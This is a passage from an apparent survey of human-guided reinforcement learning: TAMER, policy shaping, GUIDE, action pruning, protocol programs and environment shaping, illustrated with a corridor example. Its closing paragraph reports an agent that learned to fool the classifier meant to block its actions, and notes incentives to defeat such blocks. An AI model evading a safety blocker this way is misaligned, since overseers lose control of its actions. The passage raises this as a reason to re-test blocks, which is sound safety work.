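In most experiments so far, the adviser was a program or a rule researchers had written in advance. Unlike a program, which can judge thousands of moves without tiring and answers immediately, people answer late, contradict themselves and stop when they lose interest. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out in *GUIDE* (2024) that most studies of live human feedback have had fewer than ten participants, often including the researchers who designed the method.

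### Learning to predict a person's ratings

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method meant to let people who cannot program train an agent. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER ignores the task's own reward. It learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

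TAMER does not add up future ratings, which amounts to using a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when rating it. The agent therefore only has to learn to predict the ratings. After each rating h, it moves its prediction towards h. If the trainer gives no rating, the prediction stays the same, because the trainer may be looking away. The agent also needs no random exploration, because if it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until another action has a higher predicted rating.

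In a fast task, the agent has often taken several more actions by the time a trainer's rating arrives. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because the assumed delay is at least 0.2 seconds. The step before it gets 25 per cent of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

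Nine people trained agents that played Tetris at less than one move per second. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Another learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and did not improve during the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better.

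Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car. On average, these agents beat a well-tuned Sarsa learner for the first five episodes and performed about as well as it did afterwards. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than Sarsa. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. These results leave out the practice runs, so they understate how much human time the method needs.

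### Combining ratings with the task's own reward

TAMER learns quickly, but its trainer's judgement limits how well it can perform, so an agent that learns more slowly from the task's reward can eventually overtake it. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both advantages by giving a Sarsa learner the finished function Ĥ. They tested eight ways of doing so in Mountain Car. The table shows the four they carried forward, and β in the table sets the strength of the advice.

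| Method | How the predicted rating enters |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The agent learns from R + βĤ |
| Q augmentation | The agent uses Q + βĤ both to choose and to learn |
| Action biasing | The agent uses Q + βĤ to choose, but learns only from R |
| Control sharing | With probability β the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ, and otherwise makes its own choice |

Action biasing produced the highest total reward over 500 episodes, both with ratings from a typical trainer and with ratings from the best of the nineteen trainers. Control sharing came second. A potential built from the ratings, which scored each state by its highest Ĥ, had the least influence of the eight methods. Knox and Stone suggest that the agent could learn from the ratings which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better.

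The starting Q-values mattered here, as they do for potentials. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so if all values start at 0, following good advice lowers the estimates of the actions it recommends. Almost every combination worked better when the values started at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested the four methods on a second task, Cart Pole, and with a wide range of values for β. Action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa and TAMER alone on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Reward shaping helped in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even with the best β. The methods did better the more directly they changed the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the learning update.

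The corridor example suggests why. If a perfect trainer rates every action at exactly its true value, Q*, action biasing sends the agent right from the first move. But if the program adds the same ratings to the reward, with β = 1, then at every step the agent earns a rating that already counts future reward. From cell 3, finishing earns a rating of 1 and the task's reward of 1, for a total of 2. Going left earns 0.81 and coming back earns 0.9, and repeating this forever is worth 8.5, so the agent would learn never to finish.

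In these tests, the person finished rating before the Sarsa learner began. Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from the task's reward. The trainer was one of them, and each version had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. All versions earned more reward than Sarsa alone, and training from the first episode helped more than starting 20 or 25 episodes later.

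### What people mean by a reward

All these methods assume that a rating judges what the agent has just done. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people use rewards by having them teach a simulated robot, which learned by Q-learning from the sum of the person's rewards and the task's. People also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, and they changed how they taught as they came to understand the learner.

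This kind of guidance can teach the opposite of what the person intends. Suppose the agent in the corridor has just stepped left from cell 2 to cell 1, and the trainer presses the approval key to encourage it to turn round. The program credits the approval to the step left.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) responded by changing the learner. They gave people a separate channel for guidance, made the agent's intentions more visible and made it respond to errors. In one version, the agent returned to its previous state after a negative reward when possible. Adding a button for encouragement also made people less likely to use the reward to encourage the agent.

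In the kitchen game used for these experiments, described on MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, people also gave more positive than negative rewards overall. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier evidence that people stop rewarding an agent once it seems to have learned the task. If the agent treats praise as part of its reward, the missing praise can lower its estimate of how good its correct behaviour is. TAMER avoids this because it doesn't learn from the absence of feedback.

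MacGlashan and co-authors handled changing standards differently. Their algorithm, COACH, treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose an agent in cell 2 goes left or right with equal probability and acts optimally afterwards. Going right is worth 0.9 and the average is 0.815, so right has an advantage of 0.085 and deserves praise. Once the agent always goes right, the average is also 0.9 and the advantage is 0, so a trainer who stops giving feedback is rating the action correctly.

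### Treating a rating as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues went further in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treating a label such as "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best rather than as an amount of reward. The method has one setting, C, the probability that a label is correct. If C = 0.5, the labels give no information.

For each state and action, the program counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. Call the result Δ(s,a). If exactly one action is best in each state and labelling errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that action a is the best one as proportional to

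C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over the other actions j)

Dividing by a factor common to all the actions leaves a simpler weight:

weight of a = (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s,a)

Suppose C = 0.8, so each net label multiplies or divides an action's weight by 4. In cell 2 of the corridor, the trainer has labelled "right" correct three times and wrong once, labelled "left" wrong once, and never labelled "down".

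| Action | Δ | Weight | Probability from labels | Agent's own estimate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 16 | 0.928 | 0.2 | 0.921 |
| Left | −1 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 0.050 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.029 |

The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. The program combines this estimate with the one from the labels by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here the agent's experience so far favours left, but the labels outweigh it. If the agent later becomes confident enough in another action, its own estimate can outweigh the labels.

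Counting labels also turns them into values, as a reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected. But the agent never collects these values as it moves, so it cannot gain by walking in circles. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, reward shaping produced such loops when labels were rare or wrong. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, they had to limit each label to a reward of 1 to prevent the loops.

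The researchers tested policy shaping with a program in place of the person so that they could control how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. The table shows the results for a small version of Pac-Man. Each number is the gain in total reward over 300 episodes, relative to an agent without labels and as a share of the maximum possible. A negative number means the labels reduced the total reward.

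| Labels | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, all correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| One move in ten, all correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| Half of moves, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Every move, 55% correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Policy shaping was never much worse than learning without labels, and in Frogger it did best in three of the four cases. But the comparison favours it, because it received the true value of C each time, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels.

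Nobody knows exactly how often a real person's labels are correct (C). When 80 per cent of labels were correct but the program assumed 55 per cent, the labels had almost no effect. Assuming 100 per cent sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse final policy, especially if labels are rare. At C = 1, a single "wrong" label reduces an action's probability to zero until a "right" label cancels it.

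Labels quickly become less useful as people become less reliable. A lead of three labels multiplies an action's weight by 12.7 when C = 0.7, but even a lead of ten multiplies it by only 2.2 when C = 0.52. The *Q-OIL* study found that C ranged from 0.52 to 0.7 for people correcting a robot.

Counting labels also requires the agent to return to the same states. For tasks with too many states for this, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that learns from the labels and allows for errors in them (*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*). They tested it only in simulation.

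### When people replace the simulated adviser

Cederborg and colleagues tried policy shaping with labels from 26 volunteers. The volunteers labelled moves in recorded games of Pac-Man instead of watching the agent learn, so they and a simulated adviser could all judge the same moves. A Q-learner then used the labels, with C set to 0.7.

The volunteers' labels helped agents more than the program's did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Without labels, agents averaged 426 on one board and 354 on the other over 1,000 games of learning. The program's labels raised these averages to 444 and 372, and the volunteers' labels raised them to 462 and 413. The program's labels were based on one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, even moves that belonged to another winning strategy, while the volunteers approved of several strategies. Tests with a simulated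 adviser can therefore underestimate what people contribute, as well as hide their faults.

The volunteers gave no label for about 30 per cent of moves. When the researchers told them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, their labels became less useful and scores fell to 447 and 371. Telling them that silence would count as criticism made little difference. Yet whatever the volunteers had been told, agents learned faster when the program treated silence as approval. This may be specific to these recordings, whose moves were much better than random, so approving all of them would also have helped. Where a move can be catastrophic, silence may only mean that the person missed it.

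*GUIDE* tested live feedback in a larger study of 50 people who had no training in the method. They gave a rating at every step by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale instead of pressing keys. The program shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the task's reward. After ten minutes, a neural network that had learned to imitate the person's ratings took over the rating for another ten.

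The agents learned from images in three games. Human feedback made little difference in bowling. In the other two games, where the agent had to find a treasure in a maze or catch a fleeing opponent, guided agents had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than unguided ones and reached the unguided agents' level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, guided agents also beat a neural-network version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

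*GUIDE* shows that adding human ratings to the task's reward works better than using ratings alone. The study did not test action biasing, so it does not show whether the reward is the best place to add ratings, and its result does not necessarily contradict Knox and Stone. The ratings are also not potential-based, so adding them may change which policy is best. In the treasure game, each step has a reward of −1, which a rating of 1 exactly cancels.

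The trainers differed widely. Before training, each person took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and spatial reasoning. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well a person's agent would do, and fast reactions helped in the chasing game. The network that takes over from a person also learns that person's mistakes and repeats them for as long as training continues.

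Researchers can avoid the reaction-time problem by collecting ratings from recordings, but then they have to decide how much to show at a time. *GUIDE* collects a rating for each step, whereas in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated whole clips in sessions of about an hour. The researchers found 50-step clips too short to judge behaviour in some tasks, but they limited clips to 200 steps because longer ones make it harder to tell which moves earned the rating.

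### What each mistake costs in the corridor

An agent can recover from some of the adviser's mistakes without help, but others last until the adviser notices them. Suppose the adviser makes a single mistake while guiding a Q-learner that acts at random a tenth of the time in the corridor.

The adviser may mistakenly believe that the goal is at the left end, and set potentials of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for cells 0 to 3, with 0 for the goal and the lava. In cell 0, bumping into the wall then earns −0.1 and a step right earns −0.325, so the agent at first prefers to bump into the wall. But bumping leaves it in cell 0, no closer to the goal. Once the values converge, bumping is worth −0.344 and going right is worth −0.271, so the agent walks to the goal. The mistake slows learning but does not change the best policy.

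Extra steps carry little penalty only if the lava is blocked. Otherwise, each time the agent acts in cells 1 to 3, it has a 1 in 30 chance of randomly stepping down into the lava, which makes the average penalty 6.7 per action. If a bad potential makes it spend 30 extra steps there, the expected penalty is 200, the same as for one fall.

Suppose that the adviser blocks the lava moves in cells 1 and 3 but forgets the one in cell 2. The agent's first attempt at that move brings a penalty of 200, and even one attempt would be unacceptable if the fall destroyed a robot. The agent learns to avoid the move but still makes it at random about once in every 30 visits. Discounted to the start of an episode, a fall from cell 2 is worth −162, so the missing block lowers the expected return by roughly 5.4 per episode for as long as the agent explores at this rate.

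Finally, suppose that the adviser blocks every lava move but also forbids "right" in cell 2. The agent can no longer reach the goal, and the best it can do is wander for a return of 0 instead of 0.729. This loss per episode is much smaller than the loss from the missed lava move, but it recurs in every episode and adds up to 729 after 1,000 episodes. Neither less exploration nor more experience helps, because the agent never sees what lies beyond cell 2.

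In the corridor, the adviser would soon notice that the agent never finishes. In a larger task with a second, longer route, the agent would reach the goal that way, and the adviser could not tell from the results that a better route existed.

### Soft restrictions and fading advice

One remedy is to make a forbidden action unlikely instead of impossible, as policy shaping does whenever C is below 1. Suppose C = 0.8 and a trainer mistakenly gives a net two "wrong" labels to the action "right" in cell 2, with no labels for the other actions. An agent with no learned preference among the actions still goes right about once in 33 visits, so it can discover that the labels were wrong.

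Correct warnings also make an action less likely without ruling it out. If the two labels warn against "down" instead, the agent falls into the lava once in about 33 visits. Ten net labels would reduce this to one visit in two million, which may be safe enough. But ten mistaken labels against "right" would make that move just as rare, and the goal would again be practically out of reach.

Griffith and colleagues' formula treats every label as independent evidence, and on that assumption enough labels always reveal the best action. Cederborg and colleagues note, however, that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Ten labels from someone with a false belief contain little more information than one, but the formula counts all ten separately. Labels from several people would help only if those people did not share the belief.

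The other remedy is to reduce the advice's influence over time. In Knox and Stone's experiments with control sharing, the chance that the person's ratings determined the action started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.98 after each episode. It drops below one half after 35 episodes and below 1 per cent after 228. Over all of training, the advice controls the equivalent of 50 episodes, which limits the damage a mistake can do. PIES, the method by Behboudian and colleagues described earlier, also reduces the advice's influence on a schedule.

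Phasing out guidance on a fixed schedule removes good advice along with the bad. Once the warnings about the lava have faded, the agent is as unprepared as one that trained with an action mask and then lost it. Carr and colleagues' gradually fading shields had the same drawback.

For live training, Knox and Stone instead made the fading depend on the trainer's activity. Their program records how recently the trainer gave feedback in similar situations. The ratings strongly influence the agent where feedback is recent, and this influence fades gradually after the trainer stops. This lets a trainer correct one part of the task late in training without disturbing what the agent has learned elsewhere. But people tend to stop giving feedback when the agent is behaving well, so if a trainer stops because the agent is avoiding the lava, the ratings that warn it away from the lava will gradually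 lose their influence.

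## Whether one teaching schema covers both methods

At each step, an agent receives a state and a reward and returns an action. A program placed between the agent and its environment can change any of the three without knowing how the agent works. Abel and colleagues base their schema, the protocol program, on this setup and present reward shaping, action pruning and training in simulation as special cases of it.

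### A program that takes the agent's place

The schema represents each participant as a function. The agent, L, takes a state and a reward and returns an action. It has a memory, so calling L(s, r) also informs it that its last action earned r and led to s. The adviser, H, can take and return information of any kind, such as a proposed action and a verdict on it. The environment is an ordinary MDP.

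Like the agent, the protocol program P takes a state and a reward and returns an action, so it can replace the agent without changing the environment. P can call L and H any number of times before returning an action. The adviser influences the agent only through P, and both the agent and the environment are black boxes to the adviser. The task is to write a P that earns more of the environment's reward than L alone.

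In the simplest program, P(s, r) = L(s, r), the agent learns without help. At the other extreme, P(s, r) = H(s, r), the adviser picks every action and the agent never takes part. Reward manipulation needs one extra line:

```
r ← H(s, r)
return L(s, r)
```

Pruning needs a loop:

```
a ← L(s, r)
while the adviser forbids a in state s:
    r ← H(s, a)
    a ← L(s, r)
return a
```

Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of the corridor and proposes "down". The program withholds the move and calls the agent again with cell 2 and a reward of −200. If the agent now proposes "right", the program passes that move to the environment, which has then advanced one step while the agent has experienced two.

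The last line has to return the action that passed the check. If a programmer writes "return L(s, r)" there instead, the agent chooses again, and the program doesn't check the new choice. An agent that picks "down" 4 per cent of the time would then fall into the lava about as often as without the program.

Training in simulation uses a copy of the task, with its own transitions and rewards:

```
s*, r* ← s, r
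while the adviser has not declared the agent ready:
    a ← L(s*, r*)
    draw a new r* and s* from the simulator
return L(s, r)
```

The program also records the simulated history so that the adviser can judge when the agent is ready. In this program, the last line must call the agent, because the agent's previous action responded to a simulated state. This call gives the agent one false transition, in which its last simulated action seems to have led to the real starting state. The schema's interface has no end-of-episode signal to mark the break.

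### The seven families

A program can change states, actions, rewards or any combination of them, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 families. Reward shaping belongs to the rewards-only family. A program in the states-only family might replace a detailed state with a few useful features until the agent learns to work them out itself.

Abel and colleagues assign action pruning to the actions-only family, but their own program withholds the action, repeats the old state and makes up a reward. It therefore belongs to the family that changes actions, states and rewards, as does training in simulation. Substitution is a better example of the actions-only family because the program replaces "down" with "right" and passes on the resulting state and reward unchanged.

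### How far reward shaping fits

Abel and colleagues argue that some program can reproduce the rewards of any shaping function F, and construct it by setting H(s, r) = r + F(s). As written, this works only if the bonus depends on the new state alone. A potential-based reward also depends on the state the agent has just left, so the program has to store that state between calls:

r ← r + γΦ(s) − Φ(previous s)

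The schema allows this because programs can have memory. If the potential changes during learning, the program must also store the value it used when the agent entered each state. It can set the potential of the goal and the lava to zero because it can detect those states. A time-out is harder to handle because the last state looks like any other and the interface does not report when an episode ends.

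The claim is too broad because it also covers potential-based advice about actions. In the form of advice described earlier, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the agent's next action. But the program has to deliver the reward before the agent chooses a′.

Adding the missing term to the reward one step late does not solve this. To keep its discounted value, the delayed γΦ(s′,a′) must become Φ(s′,a′). This cancels the −Φ(s′,a′) from the next step, so the agent gets no advice after the first step. The method also requires the agent to add the potential back when it chooses an action, and a program outside the agent cannot make it do so.

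Reward manipulation also includes replacing the task's reward with human ratings, as TAMER does. Abel and colleagues' schema puts replacement and additive shaping in one family, while Bahrpeyma puts them in separate classes. The distinction matters because the guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the agent still receives the task's own reward, so only additive shaping can have it. Abel and colleagues' schema also covers only the delivery of TAMER's ratings, because the rule that ignores future ratings is part of TAMER's learner.

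### How far action pruning fits

The pruning program keeps every forbidden action on its list from reaching the environment, whatever the list contains. But its loop ends only if the agent eventually proposes an allowed action. A trained Q-learner that no longer updates its table and always takes the action with the highest value will propose that action forever if it is forbidden, because the penalty has no effect. The loop also never ends if the adviser forbids every action in a state. The 2β rule never does this, because it always keeps the action with the highest estimate.

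The schema does not cover a mask inside the policy, because the program receives only the chosen action, not the probabilities behind it. Suppose these are 0.11 for left, 0.84 for right and 0.04 for down, and down is forbidden. If the program could call L repeatedly until L returned an allowed action, the program would get left about 12 per cent of the time and right about 88 per cent, just as with a mask. But each call to L is an experience, so the agent would also learn from every rejected choice. Even if it did not, it would compute its update from the unmasked probabilities, an error that Huang and Ontañón call naive masking.

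Langlois and Everitt's model does include masks, because it lets the executed action depend on the agent's whole policy as well as the state. But a mask requires access to the policy, so the agent is no longer a black box.

Some agents can use a mask without giving the protocol program access to their policies. In the formal model behind VAM, the chess method described earlier, Zhang and colleagues include the list of allowed actions in the state. A protocol program could do the same. A language model can read the list and avoid the other moves from the start. A Q-learner in the corridor gains nothing from the list, because it is always the same in cell 2 and so is just another label for that cell. The learner still has to try "down" to find out that the program blocks it.

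### Advice that needs access to the agent

Several of the most effective uses of human ratings change how the agent chooses actions. A protocol program cannot implement action biasing or PIES (Behboudian et al.) because both require access to the agent's Q-values.

Control sharing partly fits the schema. With some probability, the program can send the adviser's action to the environment instead of the agent's. But the agent then credits the result to the action it proposed, whereas in Knox and Stone's version the agent has access to the action that was carried out.

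The agent also cannot ask for help, because its only output is an action. An engineer could add an "ask" action that the program intercepts and answers with a hint, but the agent would have to learn when asking is useful and what the hints mean. The adviser cannot tailor advice to what the agent already knows or how it explores. Abel and colleagues accept both limits, arguing that adapting agent-specific advice to each new algorithm takes substantial effort.

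Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, choose the opposite trade-off. In their framework, advice can enter the agent when it updates its reward, during its internal processing or when it selects an action. The agent can also request advice. They argue that treating an adviser as part of the environment handicaps the agent unnecessarily. If the adviser says "left", an agent built to take advice can already interpret the word, whereas a black-box agent would have to learn its meaning by trial and error.

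### Whether one method can replace the other

The table shows how each method changes the MDP that the agent experiences.

| Method | Available actions | Where a forbidden action leads | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Unchanged | Unchanged | F added to the task's reward |
| Block with penalty | Unchanged | Back to the same state | Penalty for a forbidden action |
| Substitution | Unchanged | Where the safe action leads | Those of the safe action |
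| Mask | Forbidden ones removed | Not applicable | Unchanged |

Neither method can fully replace the other, because shaping cannot change where an action leads and pruning cannot reward progress among the actions that remain. But a large enough penalty can produce the same best policy as a ban. Suppose the adviser wants to stop the agent from going right in cell 2 of the corridor, to keep it away from the far end. With a ban, the agent's best return from that cell is 0. With a penalty of 0.5 instead, going right returns 0.4 (the discounted reward of 0.9 minus the penalty), so it is still the better choice. Only a penalty above 0.9 makes staying away the best policy.

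An adviser who does not know these values has to choose a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. Zhang and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the penalty grows without bound and the best policy gives forbidden actions zero probability. While learning, however, the agent still has to try a forbidden action to discover the penalty, and its random moves can repeat the action however large the penalty is.

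Potential-based shaping cannot imitate a ban on the best action at all, because it never changes which action is best.

A low starting Q-value comes closer to pruning. If the entry for "down" starts at −1,000, a greedy Q-learner avoids the move without ever trying it, as long as the other entries stay higher. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, they cannot fall below −10, so any starting value below −10 is low enough. A starting value of −5 is too high if the goal is ten steps away, because even the best route is then worth −6.5 and the agent will try the forbidden action before it has learned the route.

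One random move can end this temporary prune, because with a learning rate of 1 the update replaces the −1,000 with a new estimate based on the actual result. If the action was dangerous, the harm has already happened by then. But the agent can also discover that the adviser was wrong about an action, which a permanent prune would make impossible.

Setting the starting value requires access to the agent's table, but the pruning program can produce a similar entry without it. If the program blocks an attempt to move down and gives a penalty of −200, the entry for "down" drops much as it would after a real fall. After that, the agent avoids "down" when it acts greedily, and the block is needed only to stop random attempts. Blocking with a penalty therefore combines a form of reward manipulation with protection that a reward cannot provide.

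### Sorting methods by where advice enters the learner

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, classify methods by the part of the learning process that the advice changes. Reward shaping changes the reward, value shaping changes the estimated values, and policy shaping changes the policy or combines it with a model of the advice. Decision biasing changes only the current choice, without changing the agent's internal variables. Limiting the agent to a smaller set of actions is decision biasing, so this scheme separates action pruning from reward shaping, while the protocol program unites them.

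The separation helps explain why some methods work better than others. Because of discounting, a Q-value depends on how far away the goal is, whereas a person's rating usually reflects only whether the last action was good. Najar and Chetouani use this difference to explain Knox and Stone's finding that ratings help more when they affect the choice of action than when they affect the Q-value update. They also expect extra rewards to cause loops, whether the rewards come from ratings or instructions.

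They conclude that policy shaping performs better overall. Part of the evidence is Griffith and colleagues' comparison, whose set-up favoured policy shaping. The explanation for the loops is better supported, because it follows from how returns add up.

Najar and Chetouani described a single formalism for all forms of advice as an open research question. Researchers still use their classification, but the terms remain unsettled. For example, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping" for both a group of methods and one method in that group.

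### Changing the whole training environment

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, propose a broader schema. An engineer applies a function f to a reference environment to produce a shaped one. This function can change rewards, actions, observations, starting states, goals and the conditions that end an episode. The aim is to choose the f for which

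J(π*; test environment) is highest, where π* is the best policy for the shaped environment

The agent trains in the shaped environment but is scored in an unshaped one, so an f that makes the agent good at collecting bonuses but bad at the task gets a low score. The protocol program serves a similar aim, since P has to earn the environment's own reward, but Park and colleagues also tested how much each kind of change matters.

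The researchers took three simulated robots whose environments engineers had already shaped, and removed one kind of shaping at a time. The table shows scores in the unshaped environment, and these can be compared only within a column.

| Training environment | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shaping kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
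| Unshaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unshaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |

The shaped reward was essential for the hand, but the humanoid kept 69 per cent of its score without it. With unshaped actions, the humanoid lost almost all of its score and the hand lost less than half. The right kind of guidance therefore depended on the task, even though the general approach to training was the same.

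Without action shaping, the policy set the motors' torques directly. With it, engineers scaled the policy's outputs or had a controller convert them into torques. This restricted the possible commands, as pruning does, but also changed what each action meant. The driving experiments described earlier likewise suggested that changing what actions mean can help more than removing some of them.

Abel and colleagues had suggested that the families that combine several kinds of change might contain powerful methods. Park and colleagues found that such combinations are hard to design. When they improved one part of an environment at a time, the search got stuck at designs that no single change could improve. Reaching better designs required changing at least two parts together, and sometimes four.

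They also tested Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises the design as code. Using GPT-4, Eureka scored 0.986 out of 1 when it designed only the four-legged robot's reward, 0.982 when it designed only the actions, and 0.536 when it designed both together. The engineers' design scored 0.973. Newer language models may do better, but an adviser who first perfects the reward and then the action restrictions can still get stuck in the same way.

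### Wrappers and the order of changes

Programmers already use wrappers, which closely resemble protocol programs. A wrapper is software placed around an environment that changes what passes between it and the agent. Terry, Black and Hari (2020), in *SuperSuit*, call wrappers universal in reinforcement learning, and their library can apply a programmer's own functions to observations, actions and rewards. A protocol program has the same three channels, but it takes the place of the agent instead of the environment.

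Wrappers depend on a standard interface. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes one that researchers can reuse across algorithms. It also allows for environments that the agent can only partly observe, whereas Abel and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state. *SINERGYM* (2024), a testbed for controlling energy use in buildings, lets engineers nest wrappers to build complex processing.

Whether shaping remains safe can depend on the order of nesting. Suppose an adviser in the corridor uses the cell number as the potential, with 0 at the goal and the lava, and blocks "down" with a penalty of −0.01. Finishing from cell 2 then has a shaped return of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

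If the shaping wrapper sits between the environment and the block, blocked attempts never reach it. The agent gets only −0.01 for each attempt, so repeating it forever is worth −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. This is better than finishing, which is worth −1.1, so the optimal agent never finishes. If the wrapper sits outside the block, next to the agent, it treats each attempt as a step from cell 2 to cell 2 and adds 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Repeating the attempt forever is then worth −2.1, so finishing is best.

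Each wrapper is correct by itself, but the potential cancels only if the shaping reward covers every step the agent experiences, including steps that never reach the environment. The same condition applies to a protocol program that combines shaping with pruning.

### Generality and prediction

A schema that includes P(s, r) = H(s, r) allows any behaviour the adviser can produce, so no claim about how much guidance helps can hold for all protocol programs. Abel and colleagues show only that suitable programs exist for shaping and pruning. Their 2β pruning rule protects the best action, but this depends on the accuracy of the adviser's estimates and would hold without the schema. The schema also leaves out how agents explore, which is probably why pruning in Taxi helped R-MAX more than the Q-learner.

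The case for the schema is practical. Abel and colleagues added their block in Catcher to an existing open-source learning program that they treated as a black box. A fixed interface also makes fair comparisons easier, because a researcher can change only the guidance while keeping the agent and task the same. The schema also usefully distinguishes guidance that an adviser can add to any agent from guidance, such as a mask, that requires changes inside the agent.

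However, a program that runs with any agent may not affect every agent the same way. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning can ignore changes to its actions, while methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to avoid or defeat changes that lower that reward. They cite an agent in experiments by Saunders and colleagues that learned to produce inputs that fooled the classifier meant to block it. An adviser who moves a working block to a new learning algorithm therefore has to test the block again.
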